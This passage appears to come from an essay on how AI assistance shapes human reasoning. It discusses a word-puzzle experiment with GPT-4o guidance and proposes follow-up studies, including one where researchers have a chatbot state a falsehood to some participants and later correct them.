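The second experiment by Kumar and colleagues comes fairly close to such a test. 640 people solved word puzzles with a single right answer, such as finding the word ("book") that goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm". Those who had received guidance from GPT-4o did worse when they later worked alone than those who had received no help. The researchers scored only whether answers were right, but comparing the wrong answers could show whether people who had AI help made the same mistakes as each other or as GPT-4o.

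The picture-guessing game would need only a small change. The chatbot could mention a plausible falsehood to some people and the truth to others, instead of saying "mug" to some and "cup" to others. Researchers could ask everyone about the topic a month later, and then tell them the right answer.
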